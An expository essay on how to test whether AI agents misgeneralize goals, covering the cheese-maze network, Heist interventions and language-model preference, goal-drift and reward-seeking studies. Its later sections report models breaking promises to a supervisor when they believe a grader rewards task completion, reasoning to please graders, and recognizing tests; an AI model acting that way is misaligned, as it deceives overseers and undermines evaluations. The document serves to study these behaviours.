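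The behaviour at test provides two more arguments. Straight-line distances affect the choice, and some runs end at neither target, such as the one in which the mouse stopped short of the corner. The team at first dismissed such runs as exceptions to a simple pattern of cheese and corner, but later decided that the network's goals were more complex than that.

These arguments are good evidence against a utility function with fixed rewards for the cheese and the corner, mainly because the cheese's distance from the corner affects the choice so consistently.

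The team concedes that a different utility function might fit. It would have four parts:

- On every turn, the mouse gains more value the closer it is to the top-right corner.
- Reaching the cheese adds a fixed value.
- The mouse doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode.
- The mouse discounts later value.

A rough calculation shows that such a function can explain a good deal, though the team doubted it would pass a numerical test. Suppose the mouse loses one point each turn for every square between it and the corner, and ignore discounting. At the fork, the mouse can go straight to the corner or visit the cheese first. The cheese is *a* steps away, so the detour takes 2*a* turns. If the mouse is on average *D* squares from the corner during the detour, it loses 2*aD* points. The detour is worthwhile if the cheese is worth more than 2*aD* points.

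Let the cheese be worth 100 points.

| Steps to the cheese | Average distance from the corner | Cost of the detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 80 | Cheese |
| 16 | 5 | 160 | Corner |
| 8 | 10 | 160 | Corner |

The mouse is less likely to take the cheese when the path to it is longer or when the cheese is farther from the corner, and these are the two effects the team is most confident about. The calculation also fits the mouse that made a four-square detour in one maze but refused a two-square detour in another, as long as the second detour was more than twice as far from the corner as the first.

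Some of the runs that end at neither target may fit too. If the mouse heavily discounts future rewards and measures closeness in a straight line, it may stop in a dead end near the corner when the only route there first takes it farther away.

This doesn't show that the function is correct. The team chose its parts to match effects it had already observed, and no reward in training corresponded to being near the corner. To test the function, an experimenter would have to set its numbers using one set of mazes, predict the choices in another, and compare those predictions with the predictions of a model in which each goal's strength depends on the maze. The team also argues that this alternative model may be simpler to state, even if a complicated enough utility function could describe the same behaviour. Simplicity is a reasonable criterion, because a utility function with a separate value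 for every maze could fit any set of choices but would predict nothing.

### Whether stronger agents would be more consistent

One commenter on the team's statistics predicted in 2023 that the dispute would matter less as agents improved, because describing the agent as a consistent planner that seeks cheese would become simpler and more accurate. The commenter proposed training DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, on the same mazes. They offered even odds that the agent would get the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and put the chance that it would exceed 99% at about one in five.

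A member of the team replied that 90% would be somewhat surprising and 99% very surprising. The team member argued that the existing network was strong enough for the task, because a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer also learned to get the cheese every time. Even the network with *n* = 15 sometimes went to the corner. The two agreed more closely about the training levels. The team member thought there was a good chance of getting an agent that pursued cheese more generally if the cheese appeared on 25 squares scattered over the whole maze.

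Later work supports part of the commenter's prediction. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes research from 2024 and 2025 by Taufeeque and colleagues and by Bush and colleagues on an agent trained by a "model-free" method, which doesn't give the agent a model of its environment to plan with. The researchers found that the agent still plans many steps ahead by searching forwards and backwards at once, so ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a planner.

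But a planner need not have one fixed goal. It can plan an excellent route to the cheese in one maze and to the corner in another. In its reply, the team similarly distinguished choosing actions by their consequences from pursuing the same objective in every situation. A high success rate wouldn't settle whether the goal is fixed either. If an agent gets the cheese in 99% of mazes, both descriptions predict nearly all its choices, so only the remaining 1% can help distinguish them.

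### Testing consistency over time

An agent is consistent over time if it doesn't reverse its choice merely because it has started to act on it. Choices at the decision square can't test this, as the team acknowledges, because they show what the mouse does at only one position in each maze. Two mice could make the same choice at every decision square even if one then walks on to the corner and the other turns back three steps later.

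A better test is to place the mouse on every square between the cheese and the corner and read the action probabilities on each one. If the mouse heads for the corner on one square but turns back towards the cheese a few squares farther on, it will move back and forth between those squares. An agent with fixed values for the two targets never does this, because each step takes it closer to its chosen target and farther from the other.

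The position at which the mouse switches targets is also informative. Let the route between cheese and corner be *L* steps long, and let *K* be the agent's indifference distance. On a square *s* steps from the cheese, a discounting agent with fixed values heads for the cheese if *s* − (*L* − *s*) < *K*, which means

*s* < (*L* + *K*) ÷ 2.

If *K* is 6, this agent goes to the cheese from up to about 11 steps away when the route is 16 steps long, and from up to about 18 when it is 30 steps long. A mouse that responds only to nearby cheese would switch at about the same distance in both mazes. An experimenter could therefore distinguish the two by lengthening the corner branch and checking whether the switching point moves. The 2024 study of this network gives some reason to expect a fixed range, because cheese more than a few squares away hardly affected the mouse's actions in open mazes.

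### Replacing the network's record of the cheese

To find out whether the network represents the cheese as a goal, the experimenter has to look at its internal activations. A convolutional network stores its intermediate results in grids of numbers called channels. About halfway through, the maze network has 128 channels of 16×16 numbers, or 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues watched these channels while moving the cheese around and found eleven with high values near the cheese's position.

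The researchers then tested whether these eleven channels affect behaviour. They put the mouse on the decision square of one maze, replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze, and let the network finish its calculation. If the channels affect behaviour only by recording the cheese's position, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behaviour, while activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make it act as if the cheese had moved.

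In 200 mazes, replacing the activations in these channels with those from a maze with cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action in 40% of cases. Using activations from a maze with cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. The difference is too large to be chance, so the cheese's position in these channels influences the choice. The channels also carry something else, because the action sometimes changed even when the cheese's position was the same. The channels may also matter in the other 60% of cases, because a mouse that was already heading for the corner may still head there after the cheese appears to move.

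In a second comparison, the researchers measured how much the replacements changed the action probabilities, averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, and the result was less favourable.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

All the changes are small, partly because the average includes many corridor squares where the cheese makes little difference to the next step. But a replacement with cheese in the same place causes more than two-thirds as much change as a random one. Mini and colleagues admit that this difference is smaller than they would expect if the channels recorded only the cheese's position. They suggest that they may have selected channels with an unusually large effect on actions in general.

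They could also redirect the mouse by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any of their edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

### The cheese vector

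In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded all 32,768 activations with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese in the maze and once without. They called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the activations as the mouse moved, the mouse was much less likely to step towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Adding the vector had no effect.

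They made a "top-right vector" in a similar way, by comparing the original maze with a copy in which a path led farther up into the top-right corner. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to do so. Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects.

The two effects are independent, which suggests that the network processes the cheese and the corner at least partly separately, as the team's theory that it has several goals predicts. But the network could still have a single utility function, because an agent that adds up the values of two targets also needs to know where each one is.

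### Seeing the cheese and pursuing it

A reader of the team's forum posts objected that channel 55 might only encode the network's belief about where the cheese is. A hungry person who is told that the food is in another room will go there because their belief has changed, not their hunger. Similarly, the mouse may change direction because the edit makes it "see" cheese somewhere else.

The team replied that a motivation has to consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation on their own. On this view, the cheese-seeking motivation is the whole set of calculations that leads the mouse to the cheese, including the one that records the cheese's position. They added that different channels seem to make the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions.

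That is a defensible use of the word, but it makes the claim about representation much easier to satisfy. Any agent that can find cheese must register where it is and use that information. The more demanding version in the table requires a signal that affects pursuit without affecting perception, and most of the evidence suggests that the experimenters changed what the mouse perceived:

- Subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, though the researchers found a few exceptions.
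- Adding the vector does nothing, which makes sense if the network has already registered the cheese. A stronger desire for cheese should have made the mouse more likely to go to it.
- A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. A general desire for cheese shouldn't depend on the position so closely.
- When the replaced activations place the cheese far from the top right, the mouse ignores it, as it often ignores real cheese there. The decision whether to pursue the cheese therefore seems to depend on something besides these activations.

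A better candidate for a goal signal would vary with the mouse's pursuit of the cheese, not with the cheese's presence. The network's activations reveal the presence of cheese even when it is too far away to affect the mouse's actions. An experimenter could look for a change that makes the mouse ignore nearby cheese, then check whether a classifier can still read the cheese's position from the activations. If it can, the change has probably affected pursuit. Such a signal may not exist in one place, because the network could spread the decision over many small influences.

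A later analysis of the same network found influences of this kind. One channel in the last convolutional layer had high values when the mouse should go up to reach the cheese. It did this reliably when the cheese was in its training region, but elsewhere it often pointed towards the top-right corner instead. When the analyst placed the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes, setting the channel to zero raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. Some of what looks like a goal of reaching the corner may therefore come from signals that just mean "go up" or "go right".

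### Four targets in the Heist maze

In the Cape Town thesis on Heist, the agent took the blue key first in about 93% of runs, although it could have gone straight to the gem. The maze had no locks, and each object was in its own arm. The agent had trained for about 800 million steps.

The 93% is strong evidence of how often the agent makes this choice, but weaker evidence that it ranks the blue key above the gem, because in training the blue key was always the first step towards the gem. The agent may value the blue key, follow a fixed order, or have learned that the gem is out of reach until it has the keys. An experimenter could start the agent in the same maze without the blue key. If it then goes to the green key, a fixed order becomes more likely than a special interest in blue.

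In the thesis, adding the same number to every activation in a layer could change the agent's target. With +4.8 added in a late convolutional layer, the agent took the green key first in 94% of runs, and with −5.8 it took the red key first in 52%. Adding a constant in the first layer could raise the gem's share to 50%. The agent still navigated well at most settings, but at the extremes it more often failed to collect anything.

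A uniform offset contains no information about keys or positions, so it can't work by changing where the network represents the green key. The thesis offers another explanation. Strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects the keys. Adding a positive number makes the activations look like those from later in the episode, after the agent has taken the blue key and the green key is next. If so, the offset changes the network's record of progress through the task rather than how much it values the green key. This explanation doesn't cover the negative offset, and the researchers are unsure why that leads to the red key.

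In another intervention, the researchers set the activations in three arms of the maze to zero. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, whichever objects the other three contained. The network therefore seems, at least in these layers, to mark places as worth visiting instead of attaching a fixed value to each object. This is better evidence about the mechanism than the uniform offsets provide, because zero is a normal value for these activations, whereas the offsets push the network into states it doesn't reach by itself and may redirect it artificially.

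The researchers also trained simple classifiers to identify the agent's current target from its activations, with up to 99.3% accuracy. In training, however, the current target was always the first key that remained in the maze, so a classifier could succeed by detecting which keys were still there, and its accuracy may not show that the agent represents a goal. To rule this out, the researchers would need to test the classifiers in cases where the agent pursues something other than the next key in the sequence, and check that they identify the object it is pursuing.

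Most of these results come from a single checkpoint, one of 60 copies of the network saved during training. The pattern of negative activations also appeared at other checkpoints, but the role of particular channels changed. The researchers tested only one environment and one small architecture, which has five convolutional layers compared with the cheese network's fifteen, so the mechanism may be different in other agents.

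### A probability for each possible goal

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to infer goals from behaviour, without examining the network. They start from a distinction between agents, which act to increase some reward, and devices, which follow a rule without aiming at anything. Let *τ* be a trajectory, meaning the full sequence of positions and actions in an episode. For every possible reward function *R*, they need a prior probability *η*(*R*) and the probability *p*(*τ* | *R*) that an agent with that reward would produce the trajectory. The total probability of the trajectory under the agent hypothesis is then

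*p*_agent(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*),

summed over all the reward functions. They calculate *p*_device(*τ*) in the same way from a list of possible rules. In their definition of goal misgeneralization, behaviour counts as goal-directed if the policy's trajectories are, on average, more probable under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis.

The method also gives a probability for each goal after observing the behaviour:

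*η*(*R* | *τ*) ∝ *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*).

A reward function gains probability if it was plausible to begin with and makes the observed trajectory likely.

Langosco and colleagues tested the distinction between agents and devices in a small grid world, where each possible reward function gave 1 point on a single square and nothing elsewhere. Lower values in the two middle columns mean the trajectory is more probable.

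| Behaviour | −log *p*_agent | −log *p*_device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when the start square has moved | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly distinguishes an agent that has lost its skill from one that competently pursues the wrong target. However, it only tests whether the behaviour looks goal-directed. To judge whether the agent's goal is the cheese or the corner, the experimenter needs a candidate reward function for each, and the answer can be misleading if the candidates don't include the right one.

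For example, suppose the list contains only "cheese" and "corner", with equal prior probabilities, and an agent takes its preferred target 95% of the time. A mouse goes to the corner in six mazes and to the cheese in four. Each corner run favours the corner goal by 19 to 1, and each cheese run favours the cheese goal by the same factor. The difference of two runs leaves odds of 19², or 361 to 1, in favour of the corner. The odds are this high only because the cheese goal fits the ten choices even worse than the corner goal does. The corner goal still fits them very badly, since a model that gives the corner a 60% chance in each maze makes them about 260 times as probable.

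In the dispute about the cheese maze, a list that includes only fixed rewards for cheese and corner can't show that the mouse's goals depend on context. If the list includes every possible reward function, any behaviour will fit some of them, and the result depends heavily on how the prior penalises complicated ones. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. They also find the division into agents and devices restrictive, because a system made up of several agents doesn't fit it naturally. A network with several competing goals might cause a similar problem.

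The calculation is impractical in large environments. One way to get *p*(*τ* | *R*) is to train a new agent on each candidate reward and see how often it produces the trajectory. At 30 hours per training run, 1,000 candidates for the cheese maze would take one graphics processor almost three and a half years. The alternative is to assume that a trajectory's probability increases exponentially with its reward, but making the probabilities add up to 1 requires a sum over all possible trajectories. With five actions and 50 steps, there are about 10³⁵ action sequences.

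A restricted version would still be useful for the cheese maze, because the experimenter knows the maze's rules exactly and a standard algorithm can calculate the probabilities square by square without listing every sequence. The experimenter could compare a few models, including one that gives each of the two targets a fixed value, the team's four-part utility function, and one in which cheese attracts the mouse only at close range. They would fit each model to the action probabilities in one set of mazes, then test its predictions on every square of a second set.

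## Running the test on language models

A language model is a neural network that writes text in reply to a prompt. To give it a two-target test, the experimenter replaces the cheese and the corner with two answers, two tasks or two courses of action, and describes both in one prompt. The order in which the prompt lists them can sway the choice, as position can in a maze. The effort that each option takes, such as the number of tool calls, corresponds to distance. (A tool call is a request to an outside program, such as a search engine.)

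The training history is harder to reproduce. Koch and colleagues knew that the cheese and the corner had coincided because they built the mazes. Someone who tests a commercial language model usually doesn't know whether two options coincided in its training. Without a known correlation, the experimenter can't call either option a proxy, so the study measures preference but not goal misgeneralization. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally states the missing condition, which is that the two objectives must have the same optimal policies throughout training.

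### Option order and effort

Suppose a model chooses task X over task Y in 80% of runs when X comes first in the prompt, and in 50% when X comes second. The log-odds are ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20) = 1.39 and ln(0.50 ÷ 0.50) = 0. Let *α* be the preference for X without any order effect, and suppose that coming first raises the log-odds by *ω* and coming second lowers them by the same amount. Then

*α* + *ω* = 1.39 and *α* − *ω* = 0,

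so *α* and *ω* are both 0.69. The order of the tasks affects the choice as much as the tasks themselves do. Without the order effect, the model would choose X 67% of the time, but an experimenter who always listed X first would report 80%.

A strong order effect can hide a preference completely. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" in both orders. When offered $10,000 instead, it took the money in both orders, and when offered $1,000, it took the car in both. The researchers conclude that models answer "always A" or "always B" to express indifference. Their evidence is that a statistical model of the choices predicts new ones better after averaging over both orders. But averaging would also improve the predictions if the order effect were just a bias.

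In the logistic model, "always A" means only that the order effect is larger than the preference. If the preference *α* is 0.5 and the order effect *ω* is 3, the language model chooses X in 97% of runs when X comes first and in 8% when it comes second. The average is 52%, whereas the same preference with no order effect would give 62%. With ten runs in each order, there is about a one-in-three chance that the language model will answer "A" all twenty times.

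Changing the value of one option can reveal the hidden preference. GPT-4o switched to the money between $1,000 and $3,000 when the money came first, and between $3,000 and $10,000 when the car came first. An experimenter who located both switching points could estimate the car's value from the amounts between them, and the order effect from the difference between them.

Effort works in a similar way. If *α* is 0.69 and each extra tool call lowers the log-odds by 0.23, the model is indifferent when X takes three more calls than Y. The experimenter should test each number of calls in both orders and also offer two identical tasks that differ only in the number of calls. A model whose training never penalised extra calls may not prefer the task with fewer. As in the maze, the task the model starts is a better record of its choice than the task it finishes.

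### Fine-tuning on cues that agree

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, lets the experimenter create the correlation between the intended goal and its proxy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes how to do this with restaurant reviews. The intended goal is to judge whether a review is positive, and the proxy is whether it mentions the restaurant's ambiance. The researchers kept positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that don't, which left 4,038 examples where the two always agree. The test set has 4,279 counter-examples, such as a complaint that mentions the ambiance. A model that classifies this complaint as positive has followed the proxy.

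*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. After training on the filtered reviews, the model was less accurate on reversed ones than a control trained without the correlation. Adding an instruction to rely on the ambiance cue to the training prompt restored most of the lost accuracy. Prompts about another concept, such as food or shoe size, were much less effective. The wording of the training prompt can change which cue the model uses later, so experimenters comparing two training sets should use the same prompt for both.

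Low accuracy on reversed questions could also mean that fine-tuning made the model worse at the task. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), a study of models that rate image quality, checks for this with four test conditions, in which the cue agrees with the true quality, varies independently of it, is reversed, or is missing. The controls are models trained with cues that vary independently of the true quality.

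Models trained with the correlation beat their controls when the cue agreed, and all of them did worse than their controls when it was reversed. For two of the cues, an arbitrary A/B label and an irrelevant repeated sentence, removing the cue returned the model to its control's level. The model could still judge the images, but it followed the cue when there was one. The researchers also tested the models before fine-tuning and found that numerical hints and descriptions of the image's source already shifted the score. Independent training reduced both shifts to below 0.01, while correlated training increased them to above 1.3. Without the test before training, an experimenter could mistake an existing response for an effect of the new correlation.

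The test closest to the cheese maze offers a choice between two hotels. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes a Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct model trained with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. In the training pairs, hotel ratings were correlated with street numbers. When the researchers suppressed or reversed this correlation, the model chose poorly because street numbers still influenced its choices.

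Option order can be the proxy. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to the biased training questions is always option A, and the model learns to choose by position instead of correctness. In such a study, *ω* measures the misgeneralization and *α* measures how strongly the correct answer influences the model's choice. Since models often favour one position even without this training, the experimenter should compare *ω* before and after it.

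A model can learn to follow a proxy that is imperfectly correlated with the intended goal. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) examines models that learned by reinforcement learning to call a search tool when a certain cue appeared in the prompt. The cue later triggered unnecessary searches on maths problems. This happened when 80% to 100% of the training examples with the cue required the search tool, but largely disappeared at 70% and below. Making 20% of the examples with the cue counter-examples therefore did not prevent the shortcut, although smaller shares did in the mazes. The paper leaves open whether its threshold holds for other cues and amounts of training.

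A model may also have learned a cue before the experimenter's fine-tuning. Retraining without the cue can rule this out. For example, *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces a stock phrase of the Tülu 3 model, "I hope it is correct", to one set of maths examples. When the researchers left the phrase out of the fine-tuning data, the retrained model never used it.

Fine-tuning data can also contain unplanned correlations. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that how people select examples can link the task to some other feature, and that training can't separate the two. An experimenter who links ambiance to positive reviews might accidentally link length to them too, and should check that the test reviews don't differ in length.

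### Stated choices between 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues measured the preferences of 23 models without fine-tuning them first. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. The prompt allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They used a program to select the most informative of the 124,750 possible pairs and asked about each selected pair in both orders, usually ten times.

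They fitted a Thurstonian utility model, which differs from the Bradley–Terry scale in giving each outcome a spread as well as a score. The utility of outcome *x* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ*ₓ and standard deviation *σ*ₓ, and

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) ÷ √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)],

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model chooses *x* 76% of the time. If both are 0.5, it chooses *x* 92% of the time.

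In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Mazeika and colleagues also varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the utilities remained highly correlated. These results are good evidence that the answers form a broad ranking and don't depend entirely on one wording.

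Utilities measured with two different wordings can correlate highly because outcomes such as asteroid strikes and free kayaks are so far apart in value, so a high correlation is weaker evidence about close choices. Suppose true utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each wording shifts each outcome's utility by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The utilities from two wordings would then have a correlation of about 0.92, but if two outcomes' true utilities differ by 0.2, any one wording would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. An experimenter who cares about one particular pair should therefore vary the wording of that pair and report the choice rate for each version.

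The method has since spread to other subjects. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies it to 144 scenarios, few enough to cover all 10,296 pairs. Asking about each pair ten times took 102,960 calls to the model.

Neither study establishes that two of its outcomes occurred together in training, so both measure preferences rather than goal misgeneralization. The choices they measure are only stated, because the model receives neither the money nor the car. The experimenter has to let the model carry out its choices to find out whether it would act on its answers.

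### Letters, rooms and coins

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) built a text environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters for the model to read and answer. They first asked each model what it would like to talk about, then filled one room with letters on those topics. The other rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. They shuffled the rooms and letters between sessions and began each session with a tour so the model knew its options.

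The test used three Claude models from Anthropic, each with ten sessions under each of three conditions, for 90 sessions in all. In the first condition, the model could explore freely. In the second, once it had read four letters, it had to pay 20 coins to enter the room with letters on its stated interests and 2 coins to enter the room with criticism. In the third, also after four letters, it earned 2 coins for entering the stated-interests room and 20 for entering the criticism room. The table gives the average number of letters read on stated interests, followed by the average number of critical letters.

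| Model | Free exploration | Entry costs coins | Entry earns coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mostly acted on their stated interests, but Sonnet 3.7 read about equally from all four rooms. When rewards favoured the criticism room, both Sonnet models read more there, while Opus 4 read about equally from the two rooms.

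The cost condition is weak evidence of what the models would give up for their favourite letters. Each model started with 200 coins, and a single fee let it read as many letters in a room as it liked. Even if Opus 4 had paid separately for every letter, its average session would have cost only 194 coins. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save coins. The counts also include letters that the models read before the prices applied. A stricter version would count only letters read after that point, and would give the model too few coins or tool calls to visit every room.

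Comparing stated and enacted choices is still useful, because a single measure can't show whether a model's choices match its stated preferences. But the rooms have no known correlation in training, so when a model leaves its preferred letters to collect coins, it is responding to an incentive, which is not evidence of goal misgeneralization.

### A competing goal in a trading simulation

An experimenter can also give a model one goal and then push it towards another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models from Anthropic and OpenAI act as portfolio managers. The system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for a session, set the model's goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails then encouraged the other goal without ordering the model to switch.

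The researchers measured "goal drift" against a baseline run with the same goal but no such pressure. A model that put 80% of its available budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure would have a drift score of 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. They used 20 random seeds, which set the messages the model received. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. When the prompt called that goal the model's only one and told it to ignore the other, drift fell significantly in every case.

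Arike and colleagues score a run as zero if the model does better under pressure than in the baseline. This makes small scores hard to interpret. If pressure has no effect but the difference between runs varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average score will be about 0.04 instead of zero.

In another version, the model had to pursue profit for a while and then return to reducing emissions. Models were more likely to keep the old stocks than to buy more of them. The researchers suggest that models, like people, may treat inaction differently from action. But selling a stock takes a tool call and keeping it doesn't, so effort may explain part of the difference. It would help separate the two explanations to start some runs with the right stocks already in the portfolio, so that drifting would require the extra calls.

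A model may also keep buying the old stocks because it copies its earlier actions. When Arike and colleagues replaced the model's messages from the profit phase with random strings, models again drifted more after longer profit phases, although the strings contained no goal to adopt. They treat this as only suggestive evidence for copying, because most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant.

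Newer models mostly resist the direct pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), every model except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then let the other models take over a session in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

In these simulations, the goal a model states doesn't always match the one it pursues. Arike and colleagues asked models for their goal at the end of a run, and the models that drifted most also named the wrong goal most often. But some of the newer models in the follow-up named the correct goal and still failed to sell the old stocks. Asking a model for its goal is therefore a useful extra measurement, but it can't replace the record of what the model bought and sold.

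All these goals come from the prompt, so the studies measure how well a model keeps to an instruction rather than which of two correlated goals it learned. They therefore don't test for goal misgeneralization.

### The user's intent against the grader's

Much of the training of recent language models is reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's work. When the grader rewards what the developer intended, a model that learned to get high scores behaves just like one that learned the intended goal. High scores are then a proxy for that goal.

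*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the intended goal from its proxy by changing what the model believes. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of code and the company's leadership prefers another. A second copy gets documents with the preferences reversed, which is the same idea as swapping two objects in a maze. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and the researchers compare how often each one uses a given style.

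Both preferences have to change together. In early trials, the researchers told models only one authority's preference, and the models tended to assume that the others agreed. A shift towards the grader's preferred style could then have been an attempt to please the user.

The clearest result comes from a test of honesty on checkpoints from an OpenAI training run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete its task.

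| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column is calculated from the rounded percentages. In each condition, the documents gave the leadership the opposite preference. The late checkpoint kept its promise in 91% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a lack of skill does not explain its behaviour in the other condition.

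In the coding-style tests, Højmark and colleagues compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and invented European laws. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, covering three style choices, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while the pairs without the grader, which served as controls, changed comparatively little. A general increase in the models' response to the documents would have affected all the pairs. The growth in the grader's influence was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

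To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or the leadership. The method usually identified which of these a version had been trained to please, but on three of the four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training did move it towards users. A change between two checkpoints is therefore better evidence than a small preference in a single model.

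This study comes closer to testing goal misgeneralization than the simulations and questionnaires, because the grader's approval was a proxy for what the developers wanted during training. But the researchers didn't create the correlation between the two, and they don't report how often the grader and the developers agreed. If the grader sometimes rewarded cheating, some of the late checkpoint's behaviour would be a direct result of that reward. All the o3 checkpoints also come from one training run, so another run might produce a different trend.

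### Instructions, refusals and recognising the test

A choice can look like a preference when the model is just following an instruction. When Tagliabue and Dung told Sonnet 3.7 that the rooms contained 80 letters in total, it treated this neutral fact as an order and tried to read all 80, so they removed the sentence. An experimenter can find such problems by running the test with and without each sentence that isn't needed to describe the options.

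When the two options come from different people, the experimenter should swap who asks for which. Menon and colleagues put a profit goal in the system prompt and had the user ask for lower emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while some other models usually followed the user. But a model that preferred profit would also have matched the system prompt every time. Swapping the requests would distinguish obedience from a preference for profit, because only an obedient model would switch to lowering emissions.

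Refusals can distort a choice rate in the same way as runs in which the mouse reaches neither target. When Tagliabue and Dung asked models about their own wellbeing in a separate test, most commercial models refused 80% to 100% of the time, so the researchers chose models that would answer. If a prompt permits only "A" or "B", a model that would otherwise refuse may pick a letter arbitrarily, which can still distort the rate.

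Discarding refusals can create a spurious effect. Suppose a model breaks a promise in 40 of 100 runs, whatever it believes about the grader. Under one belief, it completes the other 60 runs honestly, but under a second belief, it refuses in 30 of those 60 and completes the other 30 honestly. If the experimenter drops the refusals, the rate of broken promises under the second belief rises from 40% to 40 ÷ 70 = 57%, although the model breaks its promise just as often. The experimenter should report refusals as a separate outcome, and offer each option alone to see whether the model refuses one more often.

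The hardest of these problems to control is the model recognising the test. Højmark and colleagues show a model reasoning that it should side with users because graders will reward that. Suppose a model follows the grader's stated preference in 80% of runs when it doesn't recognise the test, but in only 10% when it does. If it recognises the test in half the runs, it follows the grader's preference 45% of the time overall and appears to prefer the user slightly. Swapping the order of the options wouldn't help, because the model would side with the user in either order.

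The researchers taught the model about the grader's preferences through fine-tuning instead of stating them in the prompt, because the measurement would be spoiled if the model recognised that the test compares the grader with the user. The model can still suspect that someone is grading its work, and in this experiment it should, because the researchers want to know how it behaves when it suspects this.

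Changing the content can also make a test less obvious. In pilot sessions, Claude Opus 4 often wrote that the rooms might be a test of its reasoning or ethics. It stopped doing so in the main sessions, and Tagliabue and Dung suspect that the tone of the critical letters was the reason. But the model may still have recognized the test without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. An experimenter should therefore vary the signs of a test, such as an artificial company name or an unusually neat conflict, and check whether the choice rate changes.
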